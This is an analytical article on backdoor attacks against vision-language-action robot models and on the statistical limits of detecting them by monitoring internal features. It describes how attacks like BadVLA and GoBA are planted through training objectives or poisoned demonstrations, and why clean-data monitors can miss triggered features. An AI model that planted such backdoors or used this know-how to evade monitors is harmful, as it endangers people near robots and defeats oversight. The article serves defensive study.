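# Separability of triggered and clean features as a basis for detecting backdoors in robot models

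## Robot models, backdoors and the case for monitoring features

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. A backdoor is behaviour hidden in the model during training and activated only by a particular cue, called the trigger. The trigger may be a patch of pixels, a physical object, a phrase in the instruction or a state of the robot itself. The robot works normally unless the trigger is present, in which case it may drop what it is holding, fail at its task or carry out a different task chosen by the attacker.

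A model represents each input as a set of features, which are vectors of numbers that encode the input, or one patch of an image, at a given layer. In some backdoored VLAs, the trigger shifts these features away from where they lie in ordinary scenes. A monitor trained on ordinary features might then raise an alarm without anyone knowing what the trigger is. Research on this idea is new. *BadVLA* (2025) describes its attack as the first backdoor attack designed for VLAs, and the detectors built for these models came later.

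### From camera image to robot action

OpenVLA, an open-source model with seven billion parameters, is a useful example because many of the attacks and detectors run on it or on models derived from it. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), the model divides a camera image of 224 by 224 pixels into patches, which two pretrained vision networks process separately. DINOv2 contributes low-level spatial detail, and SigLIP contributes more information about what the objects are. The model joins the two vectors for each patch end to end, and a small network called the projector maps the result into the space in which a language model represents words. The vision networks and the projector make up the perception module. Its output is a grid of feature tokens, with 256 for each camera view in the version that Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) describe in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*.

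The image tokens then enter the backbone, a Llama 2 language model, together with the instruction tokens. Each layer lets a token take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. The image tokens come before the instruction, so in the original OpenVLA a patch's feature reflects only the picture at every layer. The later tokens combine information from the picture and the instruction, and the model uses them to work out the action. The action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. The original OpenVLA picks each number from 256 bins and runs at about six actions a second on a single consumer graphics card. It has no memory of earlier frames; *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes that the model receives one image and the instruction at each step.

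Kim and colleagues' fine-tuned variant, OpenVLA-OFT, produces a chunk of actions in one pass. To do this, its backbone lets every token use information from all the others, including later ones. A patch feature deep in the backbone can therefore also reflect the robot's task, while the same patch's feature at the exit of the perception module reflects only the image. In Kim and colleagues' simulated tests, a chunk holds eight actions, and the robot carries out all eight before the model receives its next image. Each call to the model is a policy query, and each full attempt at a task is a rollout, so a rollout of 400 steps takes 50 queries.

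A robot model computes features before it outputs actions, so a fast enough monitor could in principle stop the first triggered action chunk before the arm moves. But each chunk changes what the camera sees next. Once a backdoor has been activated, later images differ from clean ones both because the trigger is in view and because the arm has gone somewhere it would not normally go. A detector that does well only late in a rollout may therefore be detecting the arm's unusual position rather than the trigger.

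### What backdoors do and how they get in

In *BadVLA*, the attacker aims for high task success on clean inputs (those without the trigger) and harmful or erroneous actions on triggered ones. Attacks differ in what they make the triggered robot do. BadVLA's own attack makes the task fail, with a block of pixels, a red mug or a red stick as the trigger. DropVLA, also known by its earlier title TabVLA, opens the gripper. In the version that *TMT* (2026) tests, the trigger is the word "carefully" in the instruction together with a red dot in the image. GoBA uses a physical box as its trigger and redirects the robot to a new goal, which *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) describes as placing the box in a set region of the table. BackdoorVLA, an attack from *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), makes the robot perform a long action sequence of the attacker's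 choosing. A robot under GoBA reaches, grasps and places much as it would on an ordinary task, so its behavior is abnormal in fewer respects than that of a robot that flails.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a VLA in several ways. Training a large VLA is expensive, and a customer who outsources it sees little of what the provider does. *BadVLA* assumes an attacker in the provider's position, who controls the training data and procedure but not the model's architecture or later deployment. An attacker can also share a backdoored checkpoint, since laboratories routinely download open weights and fine-tune them for their own robots. A backdoor can survive fine-tuning on clean data, as with INFUSE, an attack that Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) work with in *TrustVLA*.

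The last route is through the training demonstrations. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, point to fine-tuning services that accept outside data. The attacker need not supply much of it. Poisoned demonstrations made up 4% of the training set in *AttackVLA* and 1% in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In the latter study, the triggered robot reached the attacker's target in 86.4% of cases on one simulated suite, while the clean success rate stayed at 95.2%.

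Some of these attacks also work on physical arms, though less reliably. On a seven-joint Franka arm, BackdoorVLA achieved its target sequence in half of the triggered trials, with a clean success rate of 60%. DropVLA's success rate fell from above 90% in simulation to 20% on a physical arm, with the same type of model. *TMT* ran GoBA on a smaller WidowX arm. In all of these cases the researchers planted the backdoor themselves in a laboratory, so the trials don't show how often anyone has tampered with a robot in use.

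Ordinary testing would not catch a backdoored model that performs normally without its trigger. Fu and colleagues ran a model carrying the BadVLA backdoor through four suites of simulated tasks, with 500 episodes for each condition. It succeeded in 94.0% to 98.6% of clean episodes, depending on the suite, and in none of the triggered ones. Its clean average was 97.1%, the same figure that Kim and colleagues report for an untampered OpenVLA-OFT. The exact match is a coincidence, since the two groups ran separate evaluations, but a buyer's acceptance test would have given no reason to reject the model. A longer test would not help, because the attacker also trains the model to succeed on clean tasks. A test would have to include the trigger to reveal the backdoor, and nobody can try every object, phrase and position.

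Simple countermeasures have also performed poorly. In Fu and colleagues' tests, compressing the image or adding noise to it left the triggered success rate at zero. In *AttackVLA*, putting a protective sentence before the instruction stopped BackdoorVLA completely but also reduced clean success to zero. Another option is to monitor the robot's actions, but under GoBA the individual actions look legitimate, and Fu and colleagues argue that an output monitor may react too late in a long task. The obvious next option is to monitor the model's internal features.

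### LIBERO and the measures of success

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues built it to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, and supplied 50 human demonstrations per task (*LIBERO*, 2023). An attempt succeeds when the simulator finds that every condition of the task's goal holds, such as the drawer being open and the bowl being inside it. VLA researchers normally use 40 of the tasks, in four suites of ten (*DIVA*, 2026). LIBERO-Spatial keeps the objects and varies where the target bowl stands, LIBERO-Object varies the item to be moved, and LIBERO-Goal keeps the scene fixed and varies what the robot has to do. LIBERO-Long consists of tasks with several stages and is the same suite as LIBERO-10 (*RoMAN-Flow*, 2026), the name that most security papers use. The choice of suite affects how hard detection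 is, because a new task in LIBERO-10 can bring new objects and a new layout, while a new task in LIBERO-Goal shows the camera familiar things.

The attack success rate has no single definition, and the differences are large enough to mislead. *BadVLA* uses

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\min\!\left(1,\ \Big(1-\frac{SR_{w}}{\widehat{SR}_{w}}\Big)\cdot\frac{SR_{w/o}}{\widehat{SR}_{w/o}}\right)\times 100\%$$

where $SR$ is the task success rate of the backdoored model, the hat marks an untampered baseline, and the subscripts stand for with and without the trigger. On LIBERO-10, with a pixel block as trigger, the baseline succeeded 96.7% of the time in both conditions. The backdoored model managed 95.0% without the trigger and 0% with it, which gives (1 − 0) × 95.0/96.7, or 98.2%. The second factor penalises an attack that spoils the model for normal use. Two cruder poisoning methods in the same paper wrecked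 it altogether and scored zero.

For attacks that only disrupt the robot's task, *AttackVLA* measures attack success as one minus the task success rate with the trigger present. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this measure includes failures that would have happened anyway. After BackdoorVLA training, SpatialVLA, another VLA in their study, completed between 14.3% and 23% of clean LIBERO-10 attempts, so the formula would give an attack success rate of at least 77% even without a trigger. For BackdoorVLA, they use a much stricter test, the share of triggered trials in which the robot performs the attacker's chosen sequence.

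Detectors need their own measures, which *TMT* defines over whole rollouts. The detection rate is the share of triggered rollouts in which the detector raises an alarm on at least one query, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for clean rollouts. Small per-query error rates therefore add up. If its errors were independent, a detector that wrongly flags one clean query in a thousand would raise a false alarm in about 5% of clean rollouts of 50 queries.

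The third measure, AUC, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random triggered case scores higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means perfect separation in the wrong direction. One detector in *TMT*'s comparison, built on feature statistics, had an AUC of 0.001 against BadVLA, so it rated nearly every triggered rollout as more normal than the clean ones. A detector with a high AUC can still miss attacks if its alarm threshold is in the wrong place. Another detector reached 0.94 against GoBA but flagged only 4% of triggered rollouts. The last measure, delay, is the number of queries between the trigger's onset and the first alarm. *TMT* averages it only over rollouts in which an alarm came, so a detector that misses most attacks can still have a short delay.

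### What the defender has to work with

The published detectors make similar assumptions about the defender. In *TMT*, the defender can read the model's internal features while it runs and has a clean reference set of trusted rollouts without the trigger, from which the detector learns what normal features look like. The defender has no triggered examples, no description of the trigger and no untampered copy of the model for comparison. Fu and colleagues assume a similar user, who has a downloaded checkpoint and a few clean episodes recorded in the robot's own workplace. These assumptions fit a laboratory that runs open weights on its own machines, but not a customer who uses the model through a remote service and receives only actions.

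The defender has to assume that the "trusted" clean rollouts are free of the trigger. They come from the suspect model itself, and a defender who does not know the trigger cannot look for it in the recordings. If the trigger is a red mug, one may have been on the table during the recording. Bera, the defence by Li and colleagues, draws its reference from episodes in which the robot completed its task, which is at least indirect evidence that the backdoor did not fire. *TMT* counts a rollout as clean whether or not the task succeeded, so it relies more on the defender's knowledge of the scene.

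### Four premises

The case for feature-based detection rests on four claims, and it needs all of them:

1. The trigger moves the model's features.
2. A monitor that has seen only clean data can notice the move.
3. Ordinary novelty does not look the same.
4. The alarm comes early enough to act on.

*TMT* lists similar requirements for a detector. It should learn from clean rollouts alone, distinguish triggered from clean behaviour even when the actions are the same, generalise to unseen tasks (tasks absent from the clean reference set) and react with little delay. These requirements rest on the assumption that the trigger affects the features.

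A healthy model's features also change when somebody puts a mug on the table, so a shift caused by a trigger helps detect a backdoor only if it is larger than the shift a harmless object would cause, or in a different direction. The early evidence is mixed. In *TMT*'s plots of three attacks, triggered queries are shifted relative to clean ones, but the two sets overlap. In the Bera study, Li and colleagues found that triggered patches form a tight cluster right beside the clean features, which they regard as part of what makes the attack stealthy. Both studies used t-SNE, which distorts distances when it reduces many dimensions to two, so their plots can suggest a gap but can't show how large it is.

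Even if a trigger moves the features, the monitor must detect the movement with a score fixed in advance on clean data. The AUC of 0.001 shows that such a score can rank triggered and clean inputs in the wrong order even when their features differ greatly. The monitor also measures only how much an input differs from the data it was fitted on, so it may flag a new kitchen or a new task as well as a trigger. If it cannot distinguish them, the operator must either accept constant false alarms or raise the threshold until the monitor misses triggers.

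How early an alarm must come depends on the attack. With chunks of eight actions, an alarm that is one query late comes after the arm has made eight movements. That delay may be tolerable against GoBA, which needs a long series of movements to reach its goal. But DropVLA only needs to open the gripper, and if the gripper is holding a knife, as in the example *TMT* gives, a late alarm can prevent little of the harm.

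Even if all four claims hold for every attack published so far, they don't settle whether a working backdoor must separate its triggered features from clean ones. It must to some extent, because a VLA computes its actions from its features, so a trigger that changes the action in a given scene has to change some feature. But that change may occur outside the features being monitored. In OpenVLA, for example, a trigger phrase in the instruction doesn't affect the perception module's output, because that module never receives the instruction. The changed features may also be normal ones. A model that can follow a legitimate instruction to move a box to the corner of the table has some internal state for doing so, and a backdoor might put it in that state at the wrong time. BadVLA's features separate because its training objective includes separation, so they are only weak evidence about what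 an attacker trying to avoid separation could do.

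## What it means for triggered and clean features to be separable

"Separable" can refer to how far a trigger moves one scene's feature, how little the populations of triggered and clean features overlap, whether a flat boundary divides them, or whether a monitor could find the difference from clean data alone. Evidence for one of these is often not evidence for another. For example, a trigger can move a feature a long way and still leave it among the features of ordinary scenes.

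### One scene or all scenes

Paired displacement compares a scene $x$ with $x'$, the same scene plus the trigger. If $f$ is the part of the model that computes the feature, the displacement is the distance $\|f(x')-f(x)\|$. Researchers often report the cosine similarity of the two vectors instead:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. The training loss in *BadVLA* compares pairs of clean and triggered features, and the cosine similarity between them falls from 0.98 to 0.21 during training.

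The cosine between a scene's clean and triggered features is hard to interpret without knowing the cosine between two ordinary scenes. Suppose every feature has a common part of length 10, and each scene adds its own part of length 1, at right angles to the common part and to every other scene's part. The features of two unrelated scenes then have a cosine of 100/101, or about 0.99, and lie 1.4 apart. A trigger that lowers the cosine only to 0.98, without changing the feature's length, moves the feature by 2.0, which is further than replacing the whole scene would move it.

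A monitor on a working robot receives each scene either with the trigger or without it, never both, so it has to compare a single feature with features from other scenes. It therefore depends on population separability, which is how distinct the distribution $C$ of clean features across all scenes is from the distribution $T$ of triggered ones. Displacement, the distance a trigger moves a scene's feature, can be large even when the two distributions coincide. For example, a trigger could exchange the clean features among scenes, which would change every scene's feature but leave the distribution the same.

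AUC measures how well a particular score $s$ tells the populations apart. With $z_T$ and $z_C$ as random triggered and clean features,

$$\mathrm{AUC}=P\big(s(z_T)>s(z_C)\big)+\tfrac12\,P\big(s(z_T)=s(z_C)\big)$$

If the score is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ in both populations and the trigger raises its mean by $\delta$, the difference between a random triggered score and a random clean one has mean $\delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt2$. The AUC is therefore $\Phi\big(\delta/(\sigma\sqrt2)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

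The first worked example applies this formula to two cases with invented numbers and the same paired displacement. In both, a trigger moves every feature by exactly 2 along one direction. If ordinary scenes vary along that direction with a standard deviation of 10, the AUC is $\Phi(0.14)$, or about 0.56, which is barely better than chance. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the AUC is $\Phi(14.1)$, which is almost exactly 1.

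Separability also depends on what counts as one feature. Suppose a trigger shifts one patch out of 256 by three standard deviations, and the monitor uses only the average over all patches. If the patches vary independently, the average has a standard deviation 16 times smaller than a single patch's, but the shift is 256 times smaller. The average therefore shifts by only 0.19 of its own standard deviations, which gives an AUC of about 0.55.

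AUC measures how well a particular score separates two populations, so a poor score can give a low AUC even when the populations differ greatly. *Probability of Error for Detecting a Change in a Parameter* (2019) uses the AUC of an ideal observer, who scores each case by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the case is under one hypothesis than under the other. This is the highest AUC any score can achieve on those populations, but computing it requires knowing both distributions.

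AUC also does not account for how rare triggers are, and *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) warns against relying on it when attacked and clean cases differ greatly in number. If one rollout in 10,000 contains a trigger, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate raises about a hundred false alarms for every correct one.

### Flat boundaries and distances

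Triggered and clean features are linearly separable if some direction $w$ and threshold $b$ satisfy $w\cdot z>b$ for every triggered feature $z$ and for no clean feature. This is stricter than population separability. For example, if clean features fill a ball and triggered features form a shell around it, distance from the centre separates them, but no flat boundary does.

When both populations are normal with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the trigger shifts the mean by a vector $\delta$, the best score is linear. Its direction is $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, and its AUC is $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt2)$, where $\Delta^2=\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. The quantity $\Delta$ is the length of the shift relative to the ordinary variation in each direction. In the first worked example, $\Delta$ was 0.2 in one case and 20 in the other.

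Finding that direction requires labelled triggered examples, which the defender lacks. Researchers have them, but can easily overstate how separable the features are. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a flat boundary can split any 1,001 points in general position under any labelling, even a random one. When the features have more dimensions than there are examples, a perfect split on the data used to choose the boundary is therefore no evidence of a real difference between triggered and clean features. The boundary also has to separate them in scenes that weren't used to choose it.

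With only clean data, a natural substitute is the Mahalanobis distance from the clean mean $\mu$:

$$D^2(z)=(z-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

The Mahalanobis distance $D$ measures how far a feature is from the clean mean $\mu$, relative to how much clean features vary in that direction. A small deviation in a direction where clean features hardly vary can therefore count as much as a large one where they vary a lot. Bera, by Li and colleagues, applies this distance to individual image patches. It estimates $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ from clean patches, then flags any patch whose $D^2$ exceeds a quantile of the chi-square distribution, which $D^2$ follows for clean patches if their features are normally distributed.

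Li and colleagues also add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to every diagonal entry of $\Sigma$. Without it the matrix may have no inverse, for instance when the reference set has fewer patches than the feature has dimensions. But the constant also limits how sensitive the distance can be. In the first worked example, the trigger is easiest to see along the direction with standard deviation 0.1, where the shift of 2 adds 4/0.01, or 400, to a squared distance measured from the mean. With $\varepsilon=1$, the same shift adds about 4.

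A distance score can also rank clean and triggered cases in the wrong order, as in *TMT*'s tests, where one AUC was 0.001. This can happen when triggered features cluster near the clean mean. In 1,000 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, clean features have a squared distance from the mean of about 1,000, give or take 45. If a trigger halved the standard deviation in every dimension, the squared distance would fall to about 250, and a detector that flags only large distances would miss the triggered cases.

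### Why a t-SNE plot is weak evidence

Researchers often judge population separability by eye from a t-SNE plot. The method gives each pair of points a probability of being neighbours, which falls with distance according to a Gaussian curve. It then arranges the points on a plane so that the neighbour probabilities there, computed with a heavier-tailed curve, match the originals as closely as possible.

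Those probabilities are relative. For each point, t-SNE divides the value for one neighbour by the sum of the values for all the other points, so adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies both by the same factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, build their main result on this property. Adding a large enough constant to the squared distances in data with two well-separated clusters makes all the points almost equally far apart, but the possible t-SNE plots stay exactly the same. A plot with two perfect clusters can therefore come from data whose clusters are arbitrarily weak. They also constructed a data set with much weaker clusters than a real genetic data set of 2,638 cells but a practically indistinguishable plot.

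Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, changed the distances by at most about 1%, and obtained strikingly different t-SNE plots. Points in high-dimensional data are often nearly equidistant. In another example, adding a single point hid two real clusters. They also prove that t-SNE can't show one point as substantially far from all the others, and in their experiments it often placed distant outliers inside a cluster. This matters for backdoor detection because monitors look for outliers.

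*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) proves a more extreme failure for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. The best arrangement by t-SNE's own criterion puts nearly all the points in a tiny region, and even there most points sit beside one that was originally far away. The theorem concerns the global optimum, but the software usually finds a local one, which may look better. Earlier proofs, which Bergam and colleagues review, show that t-SNE keeps clusters apart if they are sufficiently well separated to begin with. So t-SNE plots carry some information, but an overlap in a plot is no more reliable than a gap as evidence of how the original features are arranged.

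*FLARE* (2024), a method for removing poisoned examples from the training sets of image classifiers, uses t-SNE plots of 2,000 training images to compare clean and poisoned examples at different layers. For one version of the BadNets attack, the two groups are separate in shallow and middle layers but less so in deeper ones. For another attack, WaNet, most layers show no evident separation. The plots are a good reason to examine more than one layer, but they can't establish that WaNet's features overlap. An AUC computed in the full feature space on held-out scenes would be better evidence.

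A t-SNE plot isn't a detector, because standard t-SNE computes the positions of all the points jointly and gives no rule for scoring a new one. In *TMT*'s plots, the researchers also supplied the labels that mark the triggered points, which a defender wouldn't have.

### The most that any detector can achieve

Every detector that looks at one feature and decides whether to raise an alarm has some set $A$ of features that cause one. Its detection rate is $T(A)$, the probability that a triggered feature falls in $A$, and its false-alarm rate is $C(A)$. If $t(z)$ and $c(z)$ are the probabilities of a feature value $z$ with and without the trigger, then

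$$T(A)-C(A)=\sum_{z\in A}\big[t(z)-c(z)\big]\;\le\sum_{z:\,t(z)>c(z)}\big[t(z)-c(z)\big]=\mathrm{TV}(T,C)$$

The inequality holds because the sum is largest when $A$ contains exactly the values that the trigger makes more likely. This maximum is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, it also equals half the sum of the absolute differences, or one minus the overlap $\sum_z\min\{t(z),c(z)\}$. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses the last form to detect backdoors. A detector that decides partly at random does no better, because its rates are averages of the rates for fixed choices of $A$.

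In the first worked example, the total variation distance is 0.08 when the standard deviation is 10, so no method that uses only that direction can detect more than 13% of triggered features at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Conversely, if a detector has a true detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the distance must be at least 0.7. If a detector finds no triggered features, we can't conclude anything about how far apart the distributions are.

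*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent limit for a detector that decides whether an attacker poisoned a data set. When poisoned and clean data sets are equally likely, the detector's error probability is at least $\tfrac12-\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}$, where $\mathrm{TV}$ is now the total variation distance between the distributions of whole poisoned and clean data sets. A detector that knows both distributions can reach this limit.

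There is a matching ceiling for AUC. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) gives it as

$$\mathrm{AUC}\le\tfrac12+\mathrm{TV}-\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}^2$$

and constructs a case in which the two sides are equal. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) treats the right-hand side as the AUC of the best possible detector, but in general it is only an upper bound. For two normal distributions three standard deviations apart, the total variation distance is 0.866 and the ceiling is 0.991, while the best detector reaches 0.983.

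All these limits apply to whatever data the detector receives, and a whole rollout contains more than one query. Averaging the scores from 50 independent queries, each shifted by 0.2 standard deviations, would raise the AUC from 0.56 to 0.84. Successive camera images are far from independent, so the real gain is smaller.

A second limit concerns the model itself. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the feature $f(x)$ falls in a set $B$. The same alarms would come from a monitor that looked at the original input $x$ and checked whether it belonged to the set of inputs that $f$ sends into $B$. Every detector on features therefore has an equivalent detector on inputs, with the same detection and false-alarm rates. If $T_X$ and $C_X$ are the distributions of triggered and clean inputs, it follows that

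$$\mathrm{TV}(T,C)\le\mathrm{TV}(T_X,C_X)$$

A feature map can preserve or reduce the statistical distance between triggered and clean inputs, but it can't increase it. If the trigger is a red mug, the mug is already in the pixels, so a backdoor creates no new information about whether it is there. Likewise, a deeper layer that receives only the previous layer's output can't add to the distance. If simple scores separate the deeper layer's features better, the existing difference has become easier to detect. For a VLA, the input must include the instruction and any robot state as well as the image, because a backbone feature can depend on all of them.

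Training a backdoor can still make triggered inputs much easier for a simple monitor to detect. A network can learn to respond sharply to the trigger while treating ordinary scenes much as before. This nonlinear change can move triggered features far outside the range of clean ones, where even a crude distance measure separates them. Stretching the feature space linearly wouldn't have this effect, because without the constant $\varepsilon$ the Mahalanobis distance stays the same when an invertible linear map transforms all the features.

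### What clean data alone leaves out

The total variation distance describes the best detector for someone who knows both distributions. A defender with only a clean reference set knows at most the clean one, and the second worked example, also with invented numbers, shows how much worse detection can be as a result. The features have 1,000 independent dimensions, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in clean scenes. The trigger adds 3 to one dimension and does not change the other 999.

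A detector that knows which dimension to watch faces a shift of three standard deviations, so its AUC is $\Phi(3/\sqrt2)$, or about 0.98. Now let the detector know the clean distribution perfectly but nothing about the trigger, and let it use the Mahalanobis distance over the whole space. Here $D^2$ is just the sum of the 1,000 squared values. In clean scenes it has mean 1,000 and variance 2,000. With the trigger, the mean rises by $3^2$ to 1,009 and the variance to 2,036. Both distributions are close to normal, so

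$$\mathrm{AUC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{1009-1000}{\sqrt{2000+2036}}\right)=\Phi(0.14)\approx0.56$$

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the first detector catches 91% of triggered features and the second about 7.5%. Both are applied to the same features, whose triggered and clean distributions have a total variation distance of 0.87. A monitor designed without knowing where the distributions differ can therefore miss even a large separation.

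A better score helps only partly, and only if it relies on an assumption about the trigger. If the shift is equally likely to point in any direction, distance from the mean is the best score by symmetry, and its AUC is still 0.56. A defender who expects the trigger to affect a single dimension can score each feature by its largest absolute value, which raises the AUC to about 0.64. A defender who can narrow the search to the right ten dimensions can score by distance within them, which gives an AUC of about 0.86.

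Pichler and colleagues prove a general version of this difficulty. Their detector is given the exact clean distribution but not the backdoor's. If inputs can take infinitely many values, then for any such detector there is some clean distribution and some backdoor against which it does no better than guessing. This remains true even if the clean and backdoored distributions must be almost completely separate, though not if they must have no overlap. For inputs with finitely many values, they calculate how much training data the detector would have to examine to keep its error probability at 10%. For CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour images, it would need at least $10^{3697}$ examples. They extend the result from judging training sets to judging single inputs, which is what a monitor on a robot has to do.

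A detector can miss a backdoor if it projects data onto one fixed direction and tests only whether the projections still look clean. The backdoor can change the data in other directions without changing the distribution of those projections. In one two-dimensional example, half of 150 training samples carried the backdoor and the classifier's decision boundary changed, but the test did not detect the backdoor (p = 0.24).

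The theorem covers every possible clean and backdoor distribution, so, as Pichler and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that detection must fail on a robot arm with a fixed camera and a few published attacks. They also show that under some restrictions on the possible distributions, a detector with enough clean samples can perform arbitrarily close to one that knows both the clean and backdoor distributions. Detection therefore depends as much on what a defender can justifiably assume about triggers as on how far the features move. For example, the Mahalanobis distance over a whole feature needs a shift that is large compared with the combined variation in every dimension. With this distance, the shift in the second worked example would have to grow from 3 standard deviations to about 12 to reach an AUC of 0.98.

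## How backdoors separate features in robot models

The size of the feature shift a defender can rely on depends on how the attacker trained the model. BadVLA's training objective includes moving triggered features away from clean ones. In GoBA and DropVLA, the attacker supplies demonstrations that pair the trigger with wrong actions, and any separation between triggered and clean features is a by-product of learning those actions.

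The strength of an attack does not indicate how it affects the model's features. In the OpenVLA-OFT models that *TMT* tested on LIBERO-10, all three attacks left clean success at 94% or 95%. With the trigger present, success at the original task fell to 0% under BadVLA and DropVLA and to 0.4% under GoBA.

### BadVLA: separation as the means of attack

BadVLA trains the model in two stages. The first stage changes only the perception module. It keeps the module's features for clean images close to those of an untouched copy of the original model, and pushes the feature of each triggered image away from the feature of the same image without the trigger. The second stage freezes the perception module and trains the backbone and action layers on ordinary demonstrations, so the attacker never trains the model on wrong actions.

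The robot fails because its action layers were trained only on clean features. The trigger moves features outside the region covered by training, where the layers' output is unconstrained, so the resulting actions are incoherent or lead away from the task. In the trajectories that *BadVLA* shows, the arm starts normally and goes wrong gradually as its errors add up, but the perception features shift as soon as the trigger comes into view.

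VLAs usually tolerate the small feature shift that any new object causes. Adding the red mug to scenes lowered untampered models' task success by at most 3.4 percentage points. An attack that never teaches the model a wrong action therefore has to shift the features much further, until the action layers can no longer produce the right actions.

In the OpenVLA experiments, the first stage trained only the projector and left the two vision networks before it, DINOv2 and SigLIP, unchanged. These networks must therefore already have represented triggered and clean images slightly differently, and the projector learned to magnify the difference. After this stage, a monitor would have detected a large separation in the projector's output, but no more separation in the vision networks' outputs than in an untampered model. For SpatialVLA, the first stage also changed the vision encoder, so the separation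 may begin earlier there.

### What the fall from 0.98 to 0.21 shows

The cosine similarity between clean and triggered features fell from 0.98 before the first training stage to 0.21 after it, which corresponds to an increase in angle from about 11 to 78 degrees. Both values come from the May 2025 preprint of *BadVLA*, which later appeared at NeurIPS. Since the same trigger barely moved the features before the model had the backdoor, the later gap is a result of training and not simply of the block of pixels in the picture.

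The paper doesn't state whether the reported cosines compare triggered and clean features from the same scene, as the loss does, or from different scenes. If they compare the same scene, 0.21 measures how far the trigger moves that scene's features. Triggered and clean features are then separable as populations only if ordinary scenes have much higher cosines with one another. If the cosines compare different scenes, the starting value of 0.98 means that the features of ordinary scenes were nearly parallel to one another. If clean features stayed nearly parallel, triggered features at 0.21 would lie far outside them.

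Task failure doesn't show that triggered features are separate from clean ones, because a trigger that gave each scene the features of some other ordinary scene would also make the robot fail. Monitoring results are better evidence. One part of TMT's detector, which uses only the tokens that enter the backbone and is trained only on clean rollouts, flagged every triggered BadVLA rollout at the first query, with few false alarms. So the triggered features were separate from the clean ones, at least in that copy of the attack.

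*BadVLA* also claims that its objective maps triggered inputs to an "orthogonal subspace", which would put their features at right angles to the clean ones. But the objective rewards only distance. For a clean feature $u$ and its triggered counterpart $v$, the squared distance is

$$\|v-u\|^2=\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2-2\,\|u\|\,\|v\|\cos(u,v)$$

If the lengths stay fixed, the distance keeps growing as the cosine falls past 0, where the two vectors are at right angles, and is greatest at −1, where they point in opposite directions. If the lengths can change, training can also increase the distance by making $v$ longer.

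A cosine of 0.21 between clean and triggered features is compatible with very different distances between them. If the trigger rotates the clean feature without changing its length, the two features lie about 1.3 times that length apart. If the trigger instead adds a component at right angles to the clean feature, they lie about 4.7 times the clean feature's length apart. A monitor could detect the added component from the feature's length alone, but it would need to use the feature's direction to detect the rotation.

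### What the ablation tests

The researchers also removed parts of the training one at a time. By the paper's formula, the full method had an average attack success rate of 98.8% across the four LIBERO suites. Without the term that rewards separation, the average was 1.2%, and the model still succeeded at 92.1% of clean attempts.

The ablation confirms that the separation term plants BadVLA's backdoor. This term is the only part of the training that uses triggered images. Without it, both stages use clean images only, so the model can't learn to react to the trigger. The ablation doesn't prove that every backdoor needs separated features, because one planted in some other way might work with less separation.

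Removing the term that holds clean features in place lowered average clean success to 74.2%, and to 38.3% on LIBERO-10, probably because pushing triggered features away also moves the clean ones. Even with that term, the first stage seems to disturb clean features considerably. Without the second stage, the model completed no clean tasks, although the experiments appear to have started from models that already performed well on these suites. When clean success is zero, the paper's formula gives an attack success rate of zero whatever the trigger does, so this result doesn't show whether the backdoor worked.

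Because of the disturbance, clean images may have different features in a BadVLA model than in an untampered one. A defender should therefore take the clean reference features from the suspect model itself, as *TMT* does.

### GoBA and DropVLA: separation as a by-product

BadVLA requires full access to the model's architecture and parameters and can only make the robot fail, two limitations noted in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack* (2025), which introduced GoBA. GoBA works through poisoned demonstrations. An attacker who can contribute only data cannot add a separation term to the training objective and has no direct way to suppress separation.

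*TMT* demonstrates this redirection in simulation and on a physical WidowX arm. In simulation, the robot is told to put a can of alphabet soup and a can of tomato sauce in a basket, but it picks up the trigger object, a "toxic box", and carries that instead. The physical arm is told to put a carrot in a pot, but with an eggplant in view as the trigger, it grasps an unrelated knife and moves it towards the middle of the workspace.

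DropVLA's attacker changes only selected action labels in the demonstrations, so that the robot opens its gripper when the trigger is present and otherwise carries on with its task. In *TMT*'s version, the trigger requires both the word "carefully" and the red dot. The dot changes a few image patches, and the word adds ordinary tokens to the instruction. The model first combines the image and the instruction inside the backbone, so neither the perception module nor the word tokens can represent the two together. A monitor on the backbone's input can detect the dot or the word, but the feature that opens the gripper has to form in a later layer.

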